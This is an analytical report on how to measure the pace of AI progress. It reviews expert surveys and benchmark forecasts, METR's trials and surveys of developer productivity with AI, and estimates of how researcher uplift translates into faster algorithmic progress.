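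AI may also speed up one part of training while another stays the same. If training needs two steps whose computing requirements add up, cutting one requirement to almost nothing leaves the other unchanged, as in Amdahl's law. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce temporary growth spurts. Some algorithmic improvements also give their full benefit only in larger training runs, so better ideas can't entirely replace more computers. Getting those computers takes money, electricity and permission to build. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

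Present evidence favors the view that bottlenecks will keep limiting the speedup from better coding for the next year or so. This view draws on what happened when real developers produced much more code, while most of the evidence that bottlenecks are easing comes from tasks in which people had already chosen the goal and how to measure success. Over a longer period, the evidence might no longer favor this view if models learn to choose good research questions, but they would still need computers to test the answers.

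## Asking experts how fast AI is progressing

AI researchers know things that benchmarks don't measure, such as which methods have stopped improving results and which skills nobody tests. Surveys can collect these impressions, but some answers are much easier to check than others.

| Question for an expert | What would test the answer |
|---|---|
| Has progress in your area sped up? | Another measure of progress in the same area |
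| How much of the way to human level has your area come? | Nothing, until AI reaches human level |
| What will the best score on a benchmark be next year? | Next year's best score |
| What will most experts believe in 2030? | A survey in 2030 |

People easily misread forecasts about what experts will believe. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, once reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The experts had actually predicted that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI at that time, and the institute corrected its report after a reader objected. An expert could be certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and therefore see no chance that most of the panel would.

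### Hanson's question about human level

In 2012, the economist Robin Hanson began asking AI experts he met how far their own subfield had come in the past 20 years, compared with how far it still had to go to reach human-level abilities. He also recorded whether some of them thought progress had sped up. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), a page that the research project AI Impacts kept updating, lists 14 named people and a few conference attendees. These are some of the answers:

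| Year | Expert | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Change in pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | About none |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | Not listed |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Past human level 20 years earlier | Not listed |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
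| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster |

Most of the answers were 10% or lower. If 10% of the distance took 20 years, the other 90% would take 180 years at the same pace, so Hanson concluded that human-level AI was at least a century away.

The assumption of a constant pace can fail badly, as it did for language. Under that assumption, Cardie's answer implied that the field would cover another 10% of the distance to human level in the next ten years. By then, GPT-4 could write essays and computer programs on request. Even if it still fell short in many ways, the field had surely covered more than another 10%.

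The experts also disagreed about what human level means. Faltings and Kautz both thought AI had passed human level at constraint satisfaction, which involves finding a solution that obeys a set of rules, such as a timetable. Rossi thought constraint reasoning had come only 10% of the way. One possible reason is that computers have long been better than people at solving such problems once someone has written down the rules, but not at working out what the rules should be.

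### AI Impacts' surveys of researchers

AI Impacts has put similar questions to much larger groups of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In the survey described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), respondents named the area of AI they had worked in longest and said whether it had progressed faster in the first or second half of their time in it. They also estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

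| Survey | Respondents | Faster in second half | Faster in first half | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 67% | 10% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 56% | 18% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 60% | 17% | 2047 |

The sample sizes are for whole surveys, and not everyone answered every question.

In every round, most respondents reported a speed-up. According to the preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), the median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area for five years. They were therefore comparing roughly the two and a half years up to October 2023, which included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, with the two and a half years before. Even so, a smaller share reported a speed-up in 2023 than in 2016.

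These percentages show how many people reported a speed-up, not how large it was. If progress had become slightly faster in every area, 100% could have reported a speed-up, but if it had tripled in half of the areas, only 50% might have. Researchers may also be drawn to areas where progress is speeding up, which would produce reports of acceleration even if AI as a whole advanced steadily.

AI Impacts also asked respondents what fraction of the progress needed to reach human level had happened since they started in their area. If five years covered a fifth of the distance, the rest would take another 20 years at the same pace. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, far shorter than Hanson's century or more. Part of the difference may come from the period the experts considered, since many of AI Impacts' respondents had seen only recent years.

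Respondents to the 2023 survey also estimated how much less progress AI would have made if only half as much of a given input had been available over the past decade. The inputs were researcher effort, the fall in the cost of computing, work on training data, funding, and progress in algorithms. Respondents thought cheaper computing mattered most, and researcher effort and algorithms least, but the differences were fairly small.

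We can't turn these answers into shares of progress, for the same reason that leave-one-domain-out contributions needn't add up to 100%. The inputs also overlap, since funding pays for researchers, computers and data. Grace and colleagues suspect that some people misunderstood the question, because surprisingly many said that halving an input would have made no difference or eliminated all progress.

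Small changes in wording can greatly affect the forecasts in these surveys. Some respondents named the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of being feasible, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others estimated the probability for particular years, and their answers implied 34 years. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the combined forecast was 93 years away instead of 24. Changes in the forecasts between rounds with the same wording are therefore more informative than any single date.

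### The survey published in September 2026

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026, under the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts invited people at 19,874 email addresses and that about 10% responded. The researchers gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 survey. They gave the automation of all occupations an even chance by 2098.

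A group that foresaw the pace of progress correctly would give the same date in every round. The combined forecast moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier by 2023 and another five by the end of 2024. This suggests that progress surprised experts most around the time of ChatGPT and GPT-4, before the speed-up that Epoch found in its index from 2024 onwards. But different people answered each time, which may explain part of the change.

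The new survey adds little about the period since reasoning models appeared, because respondents answered only three months after OpenAI released the first ones. It probably also includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the concern that expert surveys in general may instead include too many people who are optimistic about their field.

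Respondents also said what pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. Of these, 34% chose a faster pace than the current one, 29% chose the current pace, and 34% chose a slower one. These answers describe what researchers want, so they aren't evidence of how fast AI is improving.

### Why forecasts can move later when progress speeds up

Faster progress doesn't always make experts expect human-level AI sooner. In subsequent surveys, experts predicted later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey. The predicted date for automating all occupations moved from 2136 in 2016 to 2164 in 2022, although most respondents in both surveys said progress in their own area had sped up.

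This needn't be a contradiction, because a forecast date depends on how much is left to do as well as how fast AI is progressing. Suppose a forecaster in 2016 thinks that AI has 20 problems left to solve and solves one a year, which gives a date of 2036. By 2022, AI has solved nine of them, at 1.5 a year, but the forecaster has noticed 16 more. The remaining 27 will take 18 years at the new pace, so the date moves to 2040.

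Forecasters may also have already expected a speed-up. Someone who expected the pace to double should move their forecast to a later date if the pace rises by only half.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Benchmark forecasts are narrower than forecasts of human-level AI, but we can check them against results within a few years. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 people, including experts in several fields and "superforecasters", who have strong records of predicting many kinds of events. AI did much better than they expected on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a test of reading long texts), and the superforecasters underestimated it most, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the experts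 and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions with known answers, many of which were not about AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute has continued to ask such questions through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, panelists predicted the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of very difficult programming problems. The median expert forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems soon after the survey closed, reaching the 2030 forecast almost five years early.

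A reader noted in a comment on that post that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and a score of 14% would be about two, so the forecast for 2026 was off by only three problems. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve at least five of the 15 about 5% of the time. GPT-5.2's score is therefore unlikely to be due to luck alone, but the best score is selected from many models' scores, and each model is another chance for a lucky result.

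In a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists forecast the longest 80% time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that on 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the rise that experts had expected by the end of the year had therefore happened before the survey closed.

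To grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the 255 days between the start of the survey and the end of the year, the 80% horizon would have to double about every 216 days. METR estimated that 50% horizons doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 and every 131 days from 2023 on. If 80% horizons grow at similar rates, the experts expected progress to slow. At the 131-day rate, a 1.5-hour horizon would have reached almost six hours by the end of the year.

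The longer-range forecast looks even more cautious. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. If growth continued from the Mythos result at either of METR's rates, the horizon would reach eight hours by early 2027. The experts could still be right if growth slows sharply.

These cases may make experts look worse at forecasting than they are, because we find out that a forecast was too low sooner than we find out that one was too high. A record can only rise, so a forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low as early as January, but we cannot be sure it was too high until the year ends. A fair assessment would wait until the deadline and include every question.

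Some forecasters have done better. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in its survey for 2025 were about right on benchmarks overall, although they underestimated revenue growth. Their median date for AI better than people at every cognitive task was 2030, much earlier than AI Impacts' respondents expected, so they may have been unusually willing to predict rapid progress.

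### Asking about a future speed-up

People forecasting the overall pace of AI progress need a unit they can understand. In a pilot study, METR (2025) asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters to estimate the probability that AI progress would become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. METR described this pace as each year bringing as much progress as the three years from before ChatGPT to GPT-5.

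"Three times as fast" is easier to imagine than a number of index points, but its meaning depends on the period used for comparison. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the frontier rose by about 31 points from GPT-3.5, the generation of models behind the first ChatGPT, to GPT-5. A gain of that size every year would be only a little more than twice the recent rate of 14 points a year, because progress was slower early in the period.

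The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a pilot study on a similar question, whether progress equal to that of 2018–2024 would occur within two years. AI forecasting experts gave this a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters gave it 8%. With samples as small as METR's, replacing a few participants could change such a result considerably.

### Why experts might misjudge the pace

Experts know their own field best, and progress differs greatly between fields. The experts Hanson asked gave answers from less than 0.5% of the way to human level, for explanations that people can understand, to past human level, for constraint satisfaction. A survey's average therefore depends on which experts it includes.

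AI Impacts' respondents seem to have been too cautious about mathematics. In 2023, they expected AI to need 22 years before it could prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals. Three years later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had helped prove a new result about gaps between prime numbers. It is unclear how much the model could have done alone, but AI seems likely to reach the milestone in much less than the remaining 19 years. Experts still disagree widely about harder mathematics. In a 2025 survey cited in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of them put the likelihood that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%.

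Saturated tests can also hide progress, so an expert who follows them could think AI has slowed down. Saturation can't explain the low forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), because scores on that test had plenty of room to rise.

Frequent releases may make fast progress feel slow. A company improving by 14 ECI points a year gains 14 points per release if it releases one model a year, but only about 2.3 points per release if it releases six, which is less than the usual margin of error for recent models.

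GPT-5 may be an example. Many users found it disappointing when OpenAI released it in August 2025. Yet it scored 150 points on Epoch's index, which is about where Epoch's trend for reasoning models would be on that date if extended from its value in September 2024. Epoch sets GPT-5's score at 150 by convention, but the trend could still have passed well above or below it. GPT-5 was about 24 points ahead of GPT-4 but only three to six points ahead of o3, depending on the edition of the index, and OpenAI had released o3 less than four months earlier. People who compared GPT-5 with o3 therefore saw a small step, despite the large gain since GPT-4. Some of the disappointment may also have come from high expectations or from qualities that the index doesn't measure.

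Experts might also be right that benchmarks overstate practical gains. Before the experiments in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), twelve of the study's coauthors estimated the chance that an AI agent would write a research paper good enough to get a favourable review from the researchers who first studied the question. The median estimate was 20–30%, and seven expected a lack of creativity and judgement to be the main cause of any failure. The agents did all the engineering for two papers, but the original researchers rejected both. These experts were not too pessimistic about AI, although two papers are a weak test because both would fail 56% of the time if each had a 25% chance of success.

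By contrast, revenue is some evidence that benchmarks did not greatly overstate how useful AI was becoming in 2025. If they had, forecasters who were right about scores might have overestimated sales, but the AI Futures Project's participants underestimated them. However, customers may pay for a tool because they expect it to help or feel that it does, so fast-growing sales don't show how much more work people get done.

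## Checking felt productivity gains against measured ones

Programmers and researchers who work with AI every day use it on vague requests, half-finished projects and large existing codebases, which few benchmarks include. When they say a new model has changed how they work, that is some evidence of progress in software engineering. A company can also poll its staff about a model that outsiders can't yet try. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that one staff poll was almost the only direct public evidence of how much Claude Mythos Preview sped up Anthropic's work.

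Programmers estimating how much time AI saved them know how long a task took with AI, but have to imagine how long it would have taken without it. AI may also lead them to do tasks they would otherwise have skipped, and then it isn't obvious what they should compare.

### Speed uplift and value uplift

Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a dashboard for exploring data. It takes 2 hours with AI and would have taken 20 without it, but it is worth only as much as 4 hours of the researcher's other work. Speed uplift is how much faster a person does given tasks with AI, which here is 20/2, or ten times. Value uplift is how much more valuable the person's total output becomes, which for those 2 hours is 4/2, or two times.

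Over a 40-hour week, both figures are much smaller. If AI doesn't help with the other 38 hours, the week's tasks would have taken 38 + 20 = 58 hours without it, a speed uplift of 1.45. The week's output is worth 38 + 4 = 42 hours of other work, a value uplift of 1.05.

METR (2026) calls work like the dashboard a "Cadillac task", meaning one that people do only because AI lets them do it with little effort. Such tasks seem to be common. When Anthropic (2025) surveyed its engineers and researchers, they estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude wouldn't have happened otherwise.

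Speed uplift depends on which tasks we time, just as the gain on an index depends on whether we use the old or the new basket of tests. METR shows that, if people divide their time sensibly,

speed uplift on old tasks ≤ value uplift ≤ speed uplift on new tasks

Old tasks are those a person would do without AI, and new tasks are those they choose once they have it. In one of METR's examples, an engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between documents and pull requests. A document always takes an hour, while a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The engineer produces 4 documents and 0.8 pull requests a day without AI, and 4 of each with it. METR assumes that the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of these two quantities.

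| Measure | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, old tasks | 8 hours / 4.8 hours | 1.67 |
| Value | √(4 × 4) / √(4 × 0.8) | 2.24 |
| Speed, new tasks | 24 hours / 8 hours | 3.00 |

An engineer who reports a threefold gain with today's tasks in mind is right about those tasks but overstates the gain in value by about a third.

The ordering can fail if people misjudge where AI helps them, because they then spend time on the wrong tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord also criticised METR's assumptions about how value depends on the mix of tasks. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, METR's economists agreed that they had simplified but replied that their main point holds under broader assumptions.

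### METR's trial in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025 to find out how AI changes the time tasks take. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. Before a virtual coin flip decided whether they could use AI on a task, they described the task and predicted how long it would take. This meant they couldn't create an apparent gain by splitting AI-assisted work into smaller tasks. When they could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

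| | Change in task time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The developers thought AI had cut their time by 20%, which would have made them 1.25 times as fast. They took 19% more time, which made them only 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed with AI by about 50%.

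The developers could tell long tasks from short ones. The correlation between their predicted times and the actual times was 0.59 for tasks without AI and 0.64 for tasks with it. But the developers were wrong about the effect of AI, which they had no way to observe on a single task.

Screen recordings suggest that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers and review the results. They accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which would be easy to mistake for saving time.

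The slowdown METR measured may not apply to other kinds of programming. The projects in its trial averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards, and the slowdown was larger on tasks that developers knew well. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial at Google in which 96 engineers did a fixed task, and estimates that AI cut the time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. The tools used in both trials are long out of date, but METR's result still shows that experienced people can feel faster while working more slowly.

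### The second trial and its missing tasks

METR started a larger trial in August 2025. When it reported the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026), it had data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
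| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so both results are consistent with AI making no difference. The evidence for a change since the first trial is a little stronger. If we treat the results for the original and returning developers as independent, chance alone would rarely produce a drop from +19% to −18%. But the ten who returned may not be typical of the original 16.

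METR thinks both estimates from the second trial probably understate how much AI helped. By late 2025, many developers didn't want to do half of their work without AI, so the keenest users were more likely to refuse to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

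An invented example shows how much this can matter. A developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. With AI, five take 9 hours each and five take 2 hours each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 55, a saving of 45%. If the developer submits only the five tasks that take 9 hours with AI, the trial will show a saving of 10%.

Developers could also bias the result after the coin flip. Some were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they abandoned the slowest ones, the measured average time without AI would be too short, and AI would again seem less helpful than it was.

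Other problems could bias the result in either direction. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was busy, so they struggled to say how long the first task had taken. Some produced work of different quality with AI, or wrote more tests and documentation. Overall, developers probably saved more time than METR measured, but the trial can't show how much more. It also measured time rather than value, so it wouldn't detect a benefit from moving to more useful tasks.

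### METR's survey in 2026

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. They answered one question about speed and three about value:

- How long would last month's output have taken without AI, for work of equal value?
- How many copies of you, without AI, would your team need to replace you?
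- What fraction of the value would you have produced without AI?

The median speed uplift was 3, and the median value uplift ranged from 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. METR's ordering implies that speed uplift would be higher if people were thinking of their current tasks. But two of the questions about value, which METR designed to give matching answers, got noticeably different ones. For example, someone who would need two months without AI to match last month's output should also say that they would have produced half as much value without it.

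Respondents also answered one of the value questions for other dates. The median answer was 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5.

The sample was far from random. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and many other participants came from its staff and professional networks. People who answer a long survey about AI may use it more than their colleagues do, or have stronger opinions about it.

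METR's staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group. They knew about the first trial, and METR leans towards thinking this made their answers more accurate, but they may have overcorrected or done work that AI helps with less. Seven people reported a value uplift of at least 10 on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. A few extreme answers hardly affect a median, but milder exaggeration by many people would shift it.

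### Anthropic's staff polls

Anthropic's polls produced both lower and higher figures, but the company didn't ask the same question each time:

| Date | Respondents | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 | Productivity gain from Claude | 1.5 times on average, and 1.2 times a year earlier |
| March 2026 | 130 | Productivity uplift from Mythos Preview "relative to zero AI assistance" | About 4 times (geometric mean) |

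Anthropic's polls for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each, according to METR.

Anthropic acknowledges that the August survey wasn't anonymous and that employees may have wanted to be positive about the company's product. The figure for the year before also relied on memory.

The later result is harder to interpret because Anthropic didn't publish the exact question. Its system card refers to productivity, while The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the median respondent estimated about four times as much output. Redwood Research lists several things employees might have meant. Someone whose current tasks would take four times as long without AI could answer "four". A much stronger claim would be that AI helps as much as making every employee four times as fast at everything, including thinking, writing and meetings. Redwood Research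 guessed, with low confidence, that the speedup in this stronger sense was about 1.55 times.

METR suspects that respondents in Anthropic's polls tend to think about the speed of their current tasks. In METR's survey, the median speed uplift was 1.5 to 2.1 times the median value uplift. If the same ratio held at Anthropic, a speed uplift of 4 would correspond to a value uplift of about 1.9 to 2.7.

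A smaller survey suggests that the high figure didn't mean Mythos Preview could take over people's jobs. Anthropic asked 18 employees about the model's strengths and limits. Only one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four others gave it an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on the tools around it.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues dispute his conclusion, tried to estimate uplift at Anthropic without relying on anyone's impressions. He started from Anthropic's reported eightfold rise in merged code. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, the Cobb-Douglas rule gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The result hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers would have moved their time to other tasks, so AI must have sped up coding even more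 to produce eight times as much code.

The estimate is more sensitive to what the extra code is worth. In METR's first trial, developers seemed to write more lines for the same task when they could use AI. Allowing for this, and for AI helping less with important code, reduces Kwa's central estimate from 2.5 to between 1.8 and 2.1. The 2.5 figure would also be too high if researchers now write more code simply because they enjoy it, since Kwa assumes that they divide their time to help their research most.

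### What the figures imply about level and growth

By early 2026, AI was probably making technical workers more productive, but probably by less than the threefold speedup METR's respondents reported. The second trial's estimates correspond to developers working 1.04 and 1.22 times as fast, and the true figures were probably higher. The survey's value estimates of 1.4 to 2 times are plausible, but respondents may have overstated them. Uplift at Anthropic could well be higher, because its staff use Claude heavily and get new models early. All of these figures, including Kwa's, predate the models released in the second half of 2026.

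We can be a little more confident about the growth in uplift than about its level. If people always overstate their uplift by the same factor, the error cancels out when we compare two dates.

| Source | Period | Uplift | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's survey | August 2024 to August 2025 | 1.2 to 1.5 | 1.25 times |
| METR's trials, original and returning developers | Early to late 2025 | 0.84 to 1.22 (speed) | 1.45 times |
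| METR's survey | March 2025 to March 2026 | 1.3 to 2 (value) | 1.54 times |
| METR's survey, forecast | March 2026 to March 2027 | 2 to 2.5 (value) | 1.25 times |

Uplift grew by about half in both the trials and METR's survey, although the trials measured speed and the survey respondents estimated value. The match could be a coincidence, because the trial estimates have wide margins of error and missing tasks, and respondents may have remembered AI in 2025 as less useful than it felt at the time, knowing that it had since improved. But respondents recalled an uplift of 1.3, close to the 1.25 that developers in the first trial believed they had, so they may remember fairly well how AI felt in early 2025, even if that feeling was wrong.

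Uplift can grow through wider use as well as better models. In Anthropic's 2025 survey, employees said they had used Claude for 28% of their work a year earlier and now used it for 59%. Their reported productivity gain rose from 20% to 50%, so the gain per unit of use rose by only about a fifth. Most of the increase accompanied wider use. Better models may have led people to use Claude more, but so may practice, better tools or encouragement from managers.

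### Designs that would do better

Fixing one problem with a trial often makes another worse. Researchers could set the tasks themselves, as Google did, so that developers couldn't hold back the ones that suit AI. But those tasks might not resemble normal work, and the trial couldn't show how people use the time they save. Researchers could instead assign each developer to use AI on every task or on none. Developers could then reorganise their work around AI, but even more of the keenest users would refuse to join, and the trial would need more people to detect an effect. METR is also considering short, intensive experiments with higher pay, so that developers would be more willing to work without AI for a while.

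Trials should also let developers work on several tasks at once, since otherwise they would miss any benefit of working this way. METR (2026) studied 5,305 transcripts from seven of its staff using the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. An AI judge estimated how long the same work would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time staff spent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. The person with the largest saving ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others ran between 1.05 and 1.52.

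Transcripts are easy to study, and nobody has to work without AI. But METR treats the estimated savings as a rough upper limit on uplift, because the judge usually estimated longer task times than people did, and the transcripts include Cadillac tasks but leave out work done without AI. All the staff members who estimated their own savings gave lower figures than the judge. So people's own estimates aren't always higher than those from another method, though here the other method probably overestimated the savings.

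METR recommends that surveys ask about value instead of speed and question managers or productivity researchers, who may judge employees' gains more objectively. It also wants to survey the same people repeatedly so they don't have to rely on memory. A laboratory could also give a new model to a random half of its teams a month before the rest. People who didn't know which teams had the model could then judge the value of each team's work. Nobody would have to work without AI, but the comparison would only measure the gain over the previous model.

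### Why uplift isn't a rate of progress

Even a perfect measure of uplift, which compares people with and without AI at a single date, would not show how fast AI is progressing. Measuring that requires comparing AI systems at two dates, and the rate of progress depends on much more than the productivity of individual researchers.

Redwood Research gives a rough way to convert one into the other. It assumes that the speed of research on algorithms is proportional to

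(researchers' speed)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

If AI made researchers four times as fast at everything and computing power stayed the same, algorithms would improve about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood Research attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. If the exponent on researchers' speed were 0.3 or 0.7, which Redwood Research also considers somewhat plausible, overall progress would be about 1.3 or 2.1 times as fast, respectively.

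Anthropic expects productivity uplift to speed up AI progress even less than Redwood Research's main estimate implies. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take about a 40-fold uplift, roughly ten times what its staff reported. Redwood Research's formula puts the required uplift at 5.3-fold. If the pace of progress rises with a fixed power of uplift, Anthropic's estimate implies that the fourfold uplift its staff reported makes progress about 1.3 times as fast. The two organizations may disagree partly about what the fourfold figure means, because a poll about current tasks doesn't measure how much faster researchers do everything.

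Growing uplift may also matter less than growing computing power. Kwa estimates that computing power grows about threefold a year, which multiplies research effort by 3^0.45, or about 1.6, under Redwood Research's formula. Suppose METR's respondents were right that their value uplift rose from 1.3 to 2 in a year, and that this meant researchers did everything about 1.5 times as fast as before. That speedup would multiply research effort by only about 1.3. AI progress could therefore be fast in a year when AI hardly helped researchers, or slow down even as they felt more productive than ever.
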